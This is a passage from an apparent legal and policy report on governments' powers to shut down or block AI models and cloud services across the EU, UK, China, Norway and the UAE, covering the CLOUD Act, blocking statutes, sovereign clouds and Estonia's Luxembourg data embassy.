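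OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and refunded Italian subscribers. But the ban applied only to OpenAI's processing, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available. People could also use virtual private networks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. They also found increased interest in tools for bypassing blocks.

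In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI added privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The ban led OpenAI to make these changes long before any court considered a fine. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026.

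DeepSeek was less cooperative when the Garante asked it in January 2025 what data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. The Chinese developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website remained accessible to many people.

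The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. However, the Garante had few ways to enforce its order against a company with no Italian office, staff or known assets. DeepSeek had also released R1's weights ten days earlier, and the Garante could not use this order to stop an Italian company from running the model on its own server.

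South Korea had more success the following month. After its privacy regulator intervened, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there, then restored them in April once it had changed its privacy practices. DeepSeek also cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which had opened a case over DeepSeek's warnings about false answers and closed it after the company agreed to improve them. A country may have some influence over a company that wants to keep its users there, even if the company has no offices or assets there to seize.

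When Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, any national regulator could act alone because OpenAI had no European office responsible for its users' data. OpenAI has since made an Irish company responsible for that data, so Ireland's regulator now normally takes the lead under the GDPR. Other regulators can still impose an urgent ban in their own country for up to three months.

Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. Its regulator banned advertising based on tracking people's behavior and fined the company one million kroner a day for continuing. A board of European regulators then decided that Ireland's regulator must extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. A ban on an AI service could conceivably start with a regulator in a small country and spread across Europe the same way.

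Besides processing tied to the European market, the GDPR covers processing connected with a company's establishment in Europe, wherever the servers are. A data protection regulator might therefore have power over some processing in Stockholm for users in Canada, which the Commission's withdrawal power would not cover. But the regulator would need to find a breach of data protection law, and a model that helps people build weapons might not breach it.

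### Britain's emergency powers

The United Kingdom has no dedicated power to shut down a data centre, but in a severe enough crisis ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, told colleagues on June 2, 2026 that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

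Under this Act, the government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security in the UK. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of energy, communications, money or health services, so an AI system attacking the power grid would qualify. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including taking or destroying property. A minister could order a data center in Slough to stop running a model or have officials cut its connections.

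The government can use these powers only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate, and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Any new offense they create can carry at most three months in prison, so the regulations might work better as authority to enter a building than as a threat to a large company. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. No law ensures that British data centers have the equipment or staff to stop a particular model on command.

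Ministers also have narrower powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets them secretly order a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps for national security, if an independent judicial commissioner approves. The Act defines "operator" broadly, and the term may cover some cloud companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a deal that gives someone control of sensitive technology, possibly including model weights. They could not use it to shut down a model that its original developer was running.

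Britain's powers over its own market are easier to use against foreign companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers and app stores cut off a service that breaks the Act. This power could apply to a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share content, but the Act does not cover every AI model. Britain's version of the GDPR, like the EU's, includes a power to ban the processing of personal data.

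### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly updates cybersecurity rules for essential services. His New Clause 12, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center or an AI system in it.

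Before using these powers, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. The operator could go to the High Court if officials intervened directly.

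The clause is narrower than Sobel's description. Sobel said the power should be available when there was enough evidence that something *would* go wrong, and should cover the development of superintelligent AI. The clause requires that a compromise already exists. It also applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so it would not clearly cover an unreleased model under development in a British data center.

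The House of Commons did not add the clause to the bill. In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

In August, the government had proposed a different power, called "vendor-related directions". It would let a minister order companies in essential sectors to stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds, or to disable products they had already installed. The sectors include energy, health, transport and data centers. The plan adapts powers that Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. The government could keep the supplier's name secret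 and forbid companies that receive an order from discussing it.

These directions could affect AI models even though the text does not mention them. The supplier may be foreign, and a direction may require action outside the UK, according to the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. A minister could tell a hospital trust to stop using an American model that runs in Ireland. The order would bind only the trust, so the developer could continue to serve everyone else. To remove the model from all essential services, the minister would have to direct many organizations or a whole category of them.

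In October the British government focused on investigating and responding to incidents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about a new specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A government amendment on October 19 was meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

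Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. But Britain could not enforce an inspection in San Francisco, and the power to test a model would not include the power to stop it. The test results could still help a minister justify using another law.

### China's control over services and companies

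China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the measures with other agencies. These regulators can order a company to correct a violation, and can order it to suspend its service if it refuses or the violation is serious.

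Officials can order a suspension on political as well as technical grounds. The measures ban content that endangers national security, undermines national unity or threatens the socialist system, so an official could order a developer to suspend a chatbot for what it writes about the government, even if American or European safety researchers would not consider it dangerous.

Under the measures, the regulator must have other organizations take "technical measures" against a service that reaches China from abroad. In practice, Chinese internet providers can block the connection. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so such an order would change little for them and would leave their servers running in every other country, as an EU withdrawal could.

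China's Cybersecurity Law gives the government broader control over networks on the mainland. Officials can restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves. A revised version, in effect since January 2026, has larger fines and allows the police ministry to freeze the assets of foreign organizations whose activities seriously harm China's cybersecurity. The asset freeze might concern a foreign developer, but only if it has assets in China.

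Beijing's legal basis would be less clear if a Chinese developer ran its model on rented chips in Malaysia for customers in Brazil. The generative AI measures do not apply, because the developer is not offering the service to the public in China. The Cybersecurity Law mostly concerns networks inside the mainland, but the Data Security Law of 2021 also covers data handling abroad that harms China's national security or public interest.

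China could also use export law. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalized recommendations to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could restrict model weights similarly, but it would have the same difficulty with copies already in Malaysia as the US Commerce Department had with those in Sweden.

The government may not need to settle the legal question. The developer's managers, engineers and bank accounts are in China, where courts are unlikely to side with a company against the Communist Party leadership on a matter of national security. An instruction to headquarters could stop every copy the company controls, including those in Malaysia, but not downloaded copies of released models such as R1.

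### A country that only has the servers

Norway has no frontier AI developer, but its cold weather and plentiful hydropower suit data centers. In 2025 the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a large AI data center near Narvik, in the Arctic. If a foreign developer ran a dangerous model in a data center like this, Norway could use several laws not written for AI.

Norway's strongest legal basis for ordering a model shut down is probably the Security Act of 2018. It allows the cabinet to stop a planned or ongoing activity that poses a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests, even if another law permits the activity. In 2021 the government used it to stop the British company Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled buyer. The wording seems broad enough to allow the cabinet to stop a model that is already running, though this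 would be more disruptive than blocking a sale.

For a lesser danger, police could act to prevent or stop a crime, and could seize servers as evidence during an investigation, but they would first need to know which machines to take. Since 2025, data center operators have had to register with the communications authority and meet security requirements. Registration helps officials find the building and its operator but does not show which weights are stored there.

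Energy law is poorly suited to shutting down a dangerous model. Norwegian authorities can ration electricity during a severe shortage, but a judge might object if they used that authority to stop a model. Even if they cut the electricity, the data center's backup generators could keep the chips running.

The United Arab Emirates would rely less on a formal order. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, which leads Stargate UAE. The government could probably stop work at a G42 site with a private instruction. If a foreign company resisted, officials could use criminal law or threaten its business license. Federal criminal law applies even in the country's financial free zones, which have their own commercial laws and courts.

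The Emirates' telecommunications regulator can also order the national operators to block a service, and has long restricted internet calls this way. Blocking a chatbot would cut off users in the Emirates, but the data center could still serve users in India or Kenya. To stop that, the regulator would have to cut the data center's international connections.

Unless a treaty protected the servers, Norway could seal the building at Narvik, but the developer could then use copies elsewhere. Norway would also risk losing investment or having to compensate the building's owner. The UAE could lose even more, because its data centers depend on American chips, and Washington might refuse further licenses if the UAE shut down an American company's model without good reason.

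### The powers side by side

The last column shows the connection on which each government's power mainly depends.

| Government and power | Who decides | Who must obey | Trigger | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Developers that supply models in the EU | When "necessary and appropriate" | Market |
| EU countries: ban on data processing | Data protection regulators | Companies that handle personal data | Breach of data protection law | Market, or an office in Europe |
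| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Anyone the emergency regulations cover in the UK | Threat of serious damage | Servers and people in the UK |
| UK: vendor directions (proposed) | Ministers | Essential services that use the product | National security risk | Customer in the UK |
| China: generative AI measures | Internet regulator and other agencies | Services for the mainland public; internet providers for foreign services | Breach of Chinese law, including content rules | Market |
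| China: orders to its own developers | Several ministries, under the Party | Chinese companies, including for servers abroad | Broad national security grounds | Company |
| Norway: Security Act | Cabinet | Whoever carries on the activity | "Not insignificant" risk to national security interests | Servers |
| UAE: licensing, criminal and telecommunications law | Regulators and police; state influence over G42 | Local companies and network operators | Broad official discretion | Servers, and influence over the host |

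## When two governments claim power over the same servers: lessons from cloud disputes

In June 2026 the cloud companies had to obey only the US government. But they have dealt with conflicting demands from two governments for more than a decade, mostly over customers' emails and files. The best-known dispute began with a drug investigation in New York.

### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that investigators believed someone was using for drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it found were stored in Dublin. A district court held it in contempt, according to Justia's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). Microsoft stored each user's email near the country the user named when signing up, without checking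 the answer. Its employees in the United States could have copied the emails without help from anyone in Ireland.

In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the government argued that a warrant for emails stored abroad required Microsoft to act only in the United States. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sided with Microsoft. It found nothing in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to overcome the usual presumption against applying American statutes abroad, and reasoned that the invasion of privacy would happen where the emails were stored. Lynch (2016), a judge who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the government's arguments were stronger than the court had acknowledged and that Congress should revise "a badly outdated statute".

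In January 2017, the Second Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, over several dissents. The Supreme Court then took up the case, but the US Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018) before the Court ruled. On April 17, 2018, the Court declared the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

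The CLOUD Act replaced a test based on where data are stored with one based on who controls them. A company that provides communications, storage or computing services must preserve, back up or disclose a customer's data if the data are in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. American courts had long applied much the same test to subpoenas, as LexBlog points out. In 1983, for example, the Second Circuit upheld a demand for business records that the commodities trader Marc Rich's company held in Switzerland.

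Congress also wrote a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, based on comity, which is the respect courts give to another country's laws and interests. If American prosecutors serve Microsoft with a warrant for the emails of a Briton living in London, for example, Microsoft has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow it. To do so, Microsoft must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that handing over the emails would create a material risk of breaking British law.

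The judge can grant the request only if disclosure would break British law, the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and "the interests of justice" favor granting it. On the last point, the judge weighs factors such as how important the emails are to the investigation, Britain's interest in protecting them, the penalties Microsoft would face, and whether prosecutors could get the information another way. Microsoft must preserve the emails in the meantime but usually does not have to hand them over.

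This procedure is available only for countries that have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first two. For other countries, the Act leaves the older, judge-made rules of comity in place, and lawyers disagree about how much those rules protect a company whose only defense is that another country forbids disclosure.

### Whether the Act reaches model weights

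The CLOUD Act compels companies to preserve and disclose data, but it gives nobody the power to order a model shut down. A company that had received a preservation demand could not lawfully delete the weights it covered. European politicians often cite the Act as proof that the US government controls whatever is on an American company's cloud, but its powers are narrower than that.

Prosecutors might be able to use the Act to get a copy of some weights. If a French developer stored its model on Amazon's servers in Paris, the weights would be a customer's files, and a warrant to Amazon could plausibly cover them. Prosecutors would first have to convince a judge that the files probably contained evidence of a crime. An American developer's weights on its own servers are not customer records, so the Act would be the wrong way to get them. A subpoena to the developer would be simpler and, under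 the reasoning in the Marc Rich case, could cover a copy in Europe. Either order would give the government a copy of the weights without shutting down the model.

Lawyers also disagree about what "control" means. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) examines the phrase in its title because the outcome of cloud disputes now depends on it. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. An American parent company might have practical control over files at its German subsidiary even if German law gave it no right to demand them.

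In May 2026, a French parliamentary inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS under oath. Arnaud David of AWS argued that a company can supply only data it can technically access, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft could not provide data if the customer kept the encryption keys.

Those are reasonable answers to a demand for emails, but they don't protect against a shutdown, because a cloud company can switch off a server even if it can't read what's on it.

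### Laws that forbid obeying a foreign government

Several governments have passed laws to stop companies from obeying foreign orders. Most of these laws protect data from disclosure, and only a few could help someone resist a foreign order to shut down a model.

| Law | What it restricts | Use against a foreign shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 | Handing personal data to foreign courts and authorities | Little, since a shutdown transfers no data |
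| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval | Little, for the same reason |
| France's blocking statute of 1968 | Giving business information to foreign authorities outside official channels | Little |
| EU Blocking Statute of 1996 | Complying with listed US sanctions laws | Some, if the EU added the relevant law to the list |
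| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people or companies | Some, for Chinese customers |
| Data localization laws | Storing certain data only abroad, or in some cases abroad at all | None |

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The article still allows transfers that the GDPR permits on other grounds. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so some weights may count as personal data. Article 48 might then help a company refuse to send those weights to a foreign prosecutor, but it would not help the company ignore an order to turn the model off.

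American judges have another reason to give such laws little weight in a shutdown case. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that US competition law should not apply to conduct that was legal in Britain. The Supreme Court found no true conflict, because British law allowed the conduct but did not require it, so the insurers could obey both countries' laws. Swedish law likewise allows Amazon to run a model but does not require it to, so a true conflict would arise only if Sweden ordered Amazon to keep the service running.

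A company that cannot obey both governments can ask one of them for a license or an exemption, or ask a court to weigh the two countries' interests. If neither works, it has to decide which government can do it more harm. French prosecutors have rarely enforced France's 1968 blocking statute, and American courts have often ordered companies to produce documents despite it.

The EU Blocking Statute can limit a company's freedom to cut off service. It forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a termination like this could be void even if no American official had asked for it. But it told the German courts to consider how much the company might lose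 by defying the sanctions. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The statute's list does not include the export control law that the Commerce Department used in June 2026, but the European Commission can propose additions. If the list included that law, Amazon's European subsidiaries would have to ignore a restriction that their American parent had to obey.

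China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has fewer limits. Under it, a Chinese company that lost access to a model because of an American order could sue whoever carried out the order, if a Chinese court considered the order discriminatory. A cloud host with a large business in China would worry about this much more than a developer with none.

### Local storage and foreign control

Localization laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and India's central bank requires payment data to stay in India. A country that applied such a rule to model weights would have a copy that its police could reach. But the company could still shut down that copy from its headquarters abroad, as with Fable 5 in Stockholm.

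Microsoft France acknowledged the limits of local storage at a French Senate hearing on June 10, 2025. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

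The senators had asked Carniaux about disclosing data, but French politicians have often repeated his answer since, sometimes as if he had admitted that Washington could switch off French services. Microsoft says it has never given a French public body's data to a foreign government. At the 2026 hearing, de Bilbao said Microsoft had disclosed a private company's data in one case over the previous three years. When Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether Microsoft and AWS would have to hand over data once a judge had rejected every objection, neither gave a plain yes or no. Google's witness said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates.

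### The International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

A government can also cut off a customer with sanctions, which forbid its companies to do business with the people or organizations it names. On February 6, 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. JusticeInfo, citing the Associated Press, reports that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

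Microsoft disputes part of this story. Microsoft (2025) confirmed to Danish media "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It did not specify who disconnected Khan. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, and that it maintains the ICC decided who had access.

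In either version of events, only Khan lost an account, and the rest of the court kept working. But he lost it without any American official contacting a data center, and the Netherlands, which hosts the court, did not prevent it. Sanctions on the ICC as a whole would have put Microsoft in a much harder position, since American companies need a license to serve an organization under full sanctions.

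On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. By July 28 Microsoft had cut off Nayara's email, Teams and other services, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so the cutoff was also a problem for the Indian government.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and accused Microsoft of acting only on a "unilateral interpretation" of European law. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the court heard the case. The judge closed the case, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

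India got the service back within days, but it had advantages that Sweden would not have had in June 2026. Microsoft is an American company with a large Indian business to protect, and it was far from obvious that European sanctions required it to stop serving an Indian refiner. Anthropic and Amazon, by contrast, faced a direct threat of prosecution in their own country, and a court in Stockholm could not have protected them from it. Because Microsoft restored the service so soon, the Delhi court never decided whether India could have forced it to continue.

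### What sovereign clouds offer

Cloud companies have responded to these episodes by selling "sovereign clouds" designed to keep working if a foreign government interferes. Most use some combination of a locally incorporated company, local staff and a reserve copy of the software.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Julien Lépine of AWS told the French inquiry that it is physically separate from Amazon's other infrastructure, that only European staff run it day to day, and that it could keep operating if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it. An order to the parent company in Seattle would force the European managers to choose between their owner's instructions and their customers' wishes, and Amazon could replace those managers.

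Two French services, Bleu and S3NS, go further. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. The defense company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. In December 2025, France's cybersecurity agency awarded S3NS its SecNumCloud certification, which Google's representative said Google could never get because it is American. The French state is the largest shareholder in Thales, so S3NS would have powerful support if it decided to resist the US government.

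A reserve copy of a supplier's code is usually held in escrow, meaning that an independent party keeps it and releases it to customers if the supplier fails or withdraws. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to keep backups of its code in Switzerland and to let European partners use them if it had to stop its European services. It also promised to fight in court any order to suspend those services. European engineers using the backups would still need to learn to maintain a huge amount of unfamiliar software, probably during a crisis.

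### Whether a US-made model would keep running

Even a well-protected cloud would not guarantee access to a particular model. Cloud code held in escrow lets someone operate the servers, storage and accounts, but it does not include the weights of Claude or GPT. For a model to stay available after an order against its developer, somebody in Europe must already have the complete weights, the software that runs them and any keys needed to decrypt them. The host must also be willing to keep running the model after the developer tells it to stop.

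| Where the model runs | Who could receive a US order | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ordinary Stockholm region | Developer and Amazon | The model stops |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Developer and Amazon, as owner | The model probably stops, unless a European government intervenes |
| French-owned cloud with a closed US model on site | Developer, and the host's American suppliers | The model could keep running, against the developer's wishes |
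| European-owned cloud with released weights | Suppliers only | The model keeps running as long as the hardware works |

The third case is the hardest to predict. If the weights were on machines that S3NS controlled, no American official could reach them, and the files would keep working. But the developer would presumably withdraw its license, and a French court might order S3NS to stop simply because it was using the model without permission. The French government could try to override the license on grounds of national security, much as governments sometimes let factories make a patented medicine without the owner's consent.

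S3NS would also lose the developer's updates. Some safeguards might fail, because the model's classifiers could be running on the developer's servers. The US government could punish S3NS by restricting its access to American chips and software. France might accept that risk to keep a model its hospitals relied on, but probably not to keep a chatbot that was only slightly better than the alternatives.

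No frontier developer appears to have placed its weights in escrow for European customers. A developer that did so would have to trust the escrow agent with its most valuable secret. If the Commerce Department had already restricted the model, sending the weights abroad would also require an export license, so the developer would have to send them before any dispute began. A European government could protect itself more easily by keeping a second model ready, either one with released weights or one from a European developer such as Mistral.

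### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is considering a law that would turn promises about sovereign clouds into requirements. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, notes that three foreign companies control over 70% of the European cloud market and warns that decisions made abroad could interrupt service. Fable 5 went offline nine days later. In Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, the Irish law firm William Fry argued that the suspension had demonstrated this dependence on foreign companies.

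The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Each member state would assess which level each of its government uses requires. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the detailed criteria.

Level 1 mainly requires a company to be established in the EU and to keep its equipment and customers' data there. An American company's European subsidiary could qualify. At level 2, the subsidiary would also have to show that its foreign owner could not disrupt the service. The owner also could not use its control to make the subsidiary comply with "sanction regimes, embargoes, or any equivalent legal or administrative measures" from another country, unless EU or national law accepted them. Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled companies unless the Commission makes an exception for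 their country, and it requires staff to be EU citizens.

An export restriction like the one in June would probably count as an "equivalent" measure. Under the Commission's conditions, Amazon could then sell a level 2 service only if it had ensured that its European subsidiary would not have to carry out such an order, even though American law would require Amazon to make sure the subsidiary complied. Amazon might argue that separate management and technology were enough to meet this condition, and an auditor would have to decide whether that was believable.

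The criteria contain much less about AI models. They apply to the cloud company and its subcontractors, and a developer that only licensed its model might be neither. They do require a plan for moving to another product if a foreign government restricts a software supplier. But the proposal takes its definition of software from an earlier EU law that refers to computer code, and model weights, which are a file of numbers, may not fit that definition. A public hospital might therefore buy a cloud service that kept working after a US order but lose access to the AI model it used. The criteria don't cover hardware at all, so a level 3 service could also depend on American chips.

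The proposal has critics on both sides. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, states the objections of a trade association whose members include Google. Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, predict that the law would mostly preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security risk to manage.

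In November, members of the European Parliament were pressing to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign cloud companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the act, and they may change its criteria first.

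## Data embassies: servers that the host country agrees not to touch

Police can normally seal a server room in their own country, but their government can agree not to use that power. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed not to enter or search a room where Estonia keeps copies of its most important databases. Such a room is called a data embassy. No government appears to keep a frontier model in one yet, but a Saudi proposal would open similar sites to foreign companies and their AI systems.

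### Why Estonia wanted servers abroad

In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Estonia lost no information, but the attacks gave "considerable impetus" to the idea of keeping government systems in another country, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Many of Estonia's official records have no paper backup, so a larger attack or an invasion could leave officials unable to prove who owns a company or is entitled to a pension. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* noted that an invasion could only come from Russia.

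According to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026), Estonian diplomats at first carried hard drives of critical data to the country's ordinary embassies. Stored hard drives preserve records, but a government can't run a tax system from them, so Estonia and Microsoft tested whether the government could run some services from a commercial cloud. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* reported that this was technically feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law.

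Estonia already kept less critical data, such as information about its roads, in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. It wanted more protection for the databases it could not function without. "We wanted to be sure that the control is in our hands," Mikk Lellsaar of the economic affairs ministry said in DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*. A ministry spokeswoman told The Watch that Estonia chose Luxembourg because it had state-owned data centers with a Tier 4 certificate, the highest grade of reliability, and was willing to grant diplomatic privileges.

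Estonia planned to store ten priority databases in its Luxembourg data embassy, including the treasury's information system, the pension insurance and business registers, and the database of identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*.

### What the treaty protects

The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the data embassy treaty on June 20, 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November by 58 votes to 2. The treaty's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017). Estonia rents the room from Luxembourg but owns the servers.

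Under Article 3, the room is "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Attachment and execution are court-ordered measures that freeze property or seize it to satisfy a judgment. No Luxembourg official, whether a judge, soldier or police officer, may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or another emergency that could endanger safety and requires immediate protective measures.

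Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from "every form of legal process". Under Article 6, everything Estonia stores in the room counts as the archives of the Estonian state, which Luxembourg may not search or seize either. Luxembourg also may not censor or restrict the room's communications. These protections don't cover people, so the treaty would not give immunity to an Estonian technician who committed a crime in Luxembourg.

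Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment, but only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must protect everything as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. This clause seems intended for an invasion, when an occupying power might also claim to represent Estonia. The treaty does not specify how Luxembourg would decide between rival claimants.

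### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host country's officials may not enter the premises of a diplomatic mission without consent, and the mission's archives are inviolable wherever they are. But the Convention defines the premises as buildings used for the mission's work. No diplomats work in Estonia's server room in Luxembourg, and a pension database stored there belongs to a ministry in Tallinn, not to the embassy. Estonia could have argued that the Convention covered both the room and the data, but a Luxembourg court might have disagreed.

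The treaty's preamble therefore states that the Convention "is not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. Fernand Kartheiser, an opposition member of Luxembourg's parliament, made the same point in a motion recorded in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). He argued that the Convention's drafters could not have anticipated digital technology, and he wanted the government to seek changes to the relevant international agreements.

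Luxembourg's government told parliament in a memo that the data center is not legally or diplomatically an embassy, and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Only the 2017 treaty protects it. The treaty is slightly weaker than the Convention, which has no exception allowing officials into an embassy during a fire. The treaty's emergency clause is closer to the one in a 1963 convention on consulates.

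Jovan Kurbalija, an expert on digital diplomacy, considers the term "digital embassy" a misnomer for a protected data vault, according to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*. The term also encourages the common mistake that embassies are foreign soil. An embassy in Luxembourg is on Luxembourg's territory and subject to its laws, but the government has agreed not to enforce them inside. In the terms of the *Lotus* case, Luxembourg has kept its jurisdiction to prescribe and given up much of its jurisdiction to enforce.

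### How Estonia has used the site

Euronews (2019) reported that six of Estonia's databases were still on their way to Luxembourg in June 2019 and were due to arrive by September. A factsheet from e-Estonia (2020), Estonia's digital government showcase, described ten datasets that the country would back up regularly. If the total was also ten in June 2019, about four had already arrived by then.

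It is less clear whether Estonia could run the country from Luxembourg. e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* describes a site that can run the most critical services as well as store backups. But a Luxembourg parliamentary committee heard in October 2017 that the center would have no internet connection, which made an online attack unlikely. Estonia could still use a private line to Tallinn, but if Tallinn lost its own data centers, someone would have to connect the Luxembourg servers to a public network before citizens could use them.

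Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told Allan that a true data embassy keeps a live "digital twin" of government systems and automatically redirects users to it in a crisis. There is little public evidence that Estonia's site works this way, or that Estonia has ever needed it in an emergency. No court or arbitrator appears to have interpreted the treaty.

For now, the protection depends on the wording of the treaty and on Luxembourg's reasons to honor it, which are fairly strong. The parliamentary committee's minutes describe the main economic benefit as Luxembourg's reputation as a safe place for the data of foreign states and international institutions. One police raid on Estonia's servers would badly damage that reputation.

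### Monaco's agreement

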